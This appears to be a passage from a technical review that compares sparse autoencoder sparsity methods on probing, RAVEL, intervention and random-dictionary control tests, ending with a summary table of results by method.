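SAEBench's probing test finds the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment or a programming language. It then measures how well a simple classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka scored near the top at the usual values of L0. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing often scored similarly on this and the other SAEBench tests.

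Korznikov and colleagues tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160. The best single latent had an average accuracy of 0.721 with BatchTopK and 0.704 with JumpReLU. This difference is smaller than the standard deviations across three seeds, which were about 0.03, so it is weak evidence that either method is better.

On these tests, replacing the autoencoder with a supervised probe matters more than changing the sparsity rule. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which ordinary logistic-regression probes, trained directly on a model's activations, outperformed sparse autoencoders. On real text, autoencoders may score worse because human labels don't match the model's features, rather than because the autoencoders fail to find those features. In SynthSAEBench, the labels are the features themselves, so this explanation doesn't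 apply, yet supervised probes still did clearly better than the best autoencoder.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because they have to find the concepts without labels and the probes had a separately tuned threshold for each feature. But the probes' success shows that a linear classifier can recover the concepts from the activations.

### Interventions

A latent can detect a concept without controlling it, so SAEBench also includes tests that change latents. In one of these, RAVEL, the goal is to change a single fact, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how well the other facts are preserved.

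Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that learned professions from biased data, in which every professor was male and every nurse female. Researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data. If its accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, and a classifier trained directly on profession gets 95%, the score is 12/25, or 0.48. Targeted probe perturbation applies the same idea to data with several classes, measuring whether switching off the latents for one class harms detection of that class more than detection of the others.

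Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka did best on all three tests at an L0 of 20–200, with the clearest advantage at 65,536 latents. RAVEL scores generally rose with L0. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, BatchTopK and JumpReLU had almost identical RAVEL scores of 0.720 and 0.722.

Small differences on these tests deserve little weight. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a lot of random noise in SAEBench's probing, spurious-correlation and perturbation scores. Averaging out the noise would require many training runs, which is often too expensive on language models.

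*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a more direct test on a toy model with known features. The test presents one feature at a time, switches off the matching latent, and divides the effect on that feature's output by the average effect on the others. A ratio near 1 means the latent affects its own feature about as much as the others. The median ratio was 134 (95% interval 107–167) for TopK at k = 4 and 68 (22–106) at k = 13. The test was not run on the L1 autoencoders.

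In the degraded dictionary (k = 13), 17 of 22 latents never fired. The abstract counts all 17 as recovered, although some were matched at a cosine below 0.90. In a rerun that counted only matches above 0.90, the matched latent never fired for 2 of 22 features at k = 4 and 3 of 18 at k = 13.

All five cases in the rerun arose because the toy model stored two features in opposite directions and the autoencoder used a single latent for both. The latent fires for only one of them, because the activation function removes negative readings. The audit ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted both features as recovered. The signed cosine that Delisle and Tan use would have counted only one.

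Steering with the shared latent still worked. Forcing it to a negative value raised the missing feature's output, with ratios of 143–310. So a latent that is useless for detecting a feature can still control it well.

A first check on a published GPT-2 small autoencoder gave much weaker results. Of 83 concepts, only 7 had a latent with a cosine above 0.5, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. The median ratio for the seven was 1.6. Each concept direction came from only eight positive and eight negative prompts, so poor estimates may partly explain the weak results.

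The choice of latents to edit can also change the result. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the 50 most important TopK latents. This never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they removed from the ranking the latents that overlapped with the dominant direction, the success rates rose to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively, using the same dictionary.

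### Random dictionaries and untrained models

A high score means little if an autoencoder with random parts can get it too. Besides the two restricted versions described earlier, with decoder directions near or fixed at a random start, Korznikov and colleagues trained one whose encoder patterns stayed random. These are the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | RAVEL |
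|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The trained autoencoders were significantly better than the restricted versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the two match is too strong. On probing, where random guessing scores 0.5, the random encoder kept only about 62% of the trained autoencoder's margin over chance.

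That is still a lot for latents that respond to random patterns, probably because the test picks the best of 73,728 latents, and some will correlate with a concept by luck. The random decoder's probing score is less surprising, because probing uses only the latents' activations and this version still had a trained encoder.

At layer 19, the RAVEL scores hardly differed between versions. All of them, including those of the fully trained autoencoders, were between 0.49 and 0.51.

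These controls also limit what the tests can show about sparsity methods. If randomising half the autoencoder barely changes the scores, they could also miss a real difference in how many features TopK recovers. Restricted TopK autoencoders stayed close to fully trained ones on real activations, but that doesn't establish Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple setup.

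As another control, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders in the same way on Pythia-1B and on a version of the model with random weights. Autoencoders trained on the real model scored significantly higher on most tests, which suggests that the scores reflect something the model learned. The exception was targeted probe perturbation, though its scores aren't really comparable between models.

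Chanin used synthetic data to test the reliability of the benchmark scores. The experiment compared 35 autoencoders, covering five designs and seven values of L0, with a perfect autoencoder built from the true features and several deliberately broken ones, such as a JumpReLU autoencoder with shuffled decoder directions. A reliable score should rank the perfect autoencoder highest and the broken ones lowest. Delisle and Tan report that several scores were noisy and failed to track the recovery of true features.

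### The objection about time

Lubana and colleagues object that standard sparsity rules assume the latents at each token are independent of those at every other token, and that the number of active latents follows the same distribution throughout a text. In Bayesian terms, these assumptions correspond to the usual training loss, which adds up a separate term for each token.

In the two models Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. The number of dimensions over which activations varied also rose steadily with position in the text, so later tokens may need more latents. L1 and BatchTopK can use more latents on those tokens, but a method with a fixed k can't.

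One test of what the latents capture splits the activations of Gemma-2-2B into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part. It then measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between tokens in the latents match those in each part. L1 latents scored 0.37 for the slow part, while TopK and BatchTopK latents both scored 0.35. All three scored 0.54 for the fast part. On short stories, the latents grouped tokens mainly by word rather than by event, so different uses of "and" ended up together.

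An alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, first predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens and applies a sparsity rule only to the remainder. The predicted part scored 0.75 for slow changes and grouped story tokens by event. The method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and BatchTopK.

The evidence shows that standard latents, taken together, emphasise fast changes, but not that they miss slow features. A "Harry Potter" latent can fire throughout a passage without any rule connecting the tokens, as long as each activation contains the feature. The similarity score covers all the latents, so a few steady ones could go unnoticed among many that change.

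The objection doesn't favour one sparsity method over another either, since the three that Lubana and colleagues tested had nearly the same scores. Frequency targets ignore the order of inputs too, because shuffling the rows of the activation table doesn't change how many latents are active on any input or how often any latent fires.

### Methods against tests

The seed-stability row gives the range across models for all live latents. "Untested" marks a cell that none of these studies covers.

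| Test | L1 | JumpReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Frequency targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed stability | 69–85% | 43–68% | 46–66% | 43–71% | Rated consistent, no figure |
| Features recovered, independent features with unequal rates | Untested | 7–9% | 43% | 7–9% | Developers' own simulations only |
| Direction match and F1, SynthSAEBench | Mostly poor | Middle | Untested | Middle | Untested |
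| Probing, best latent | Tested, rank unclear | 0.704 | Close to BatchTopK | 0.721 | Untested |
| RAVEL | Below Matryoshka | 0.722 | Close to BatchTopK | 0.720 | Untested |
| Switching off latents for known features | Untested | Untested | Median ratio of 134 at k = 4 | Untested | Untested |
| Similarity to slow changes | 0.37 | Untested | 0.35 | 0.35 | Untested |
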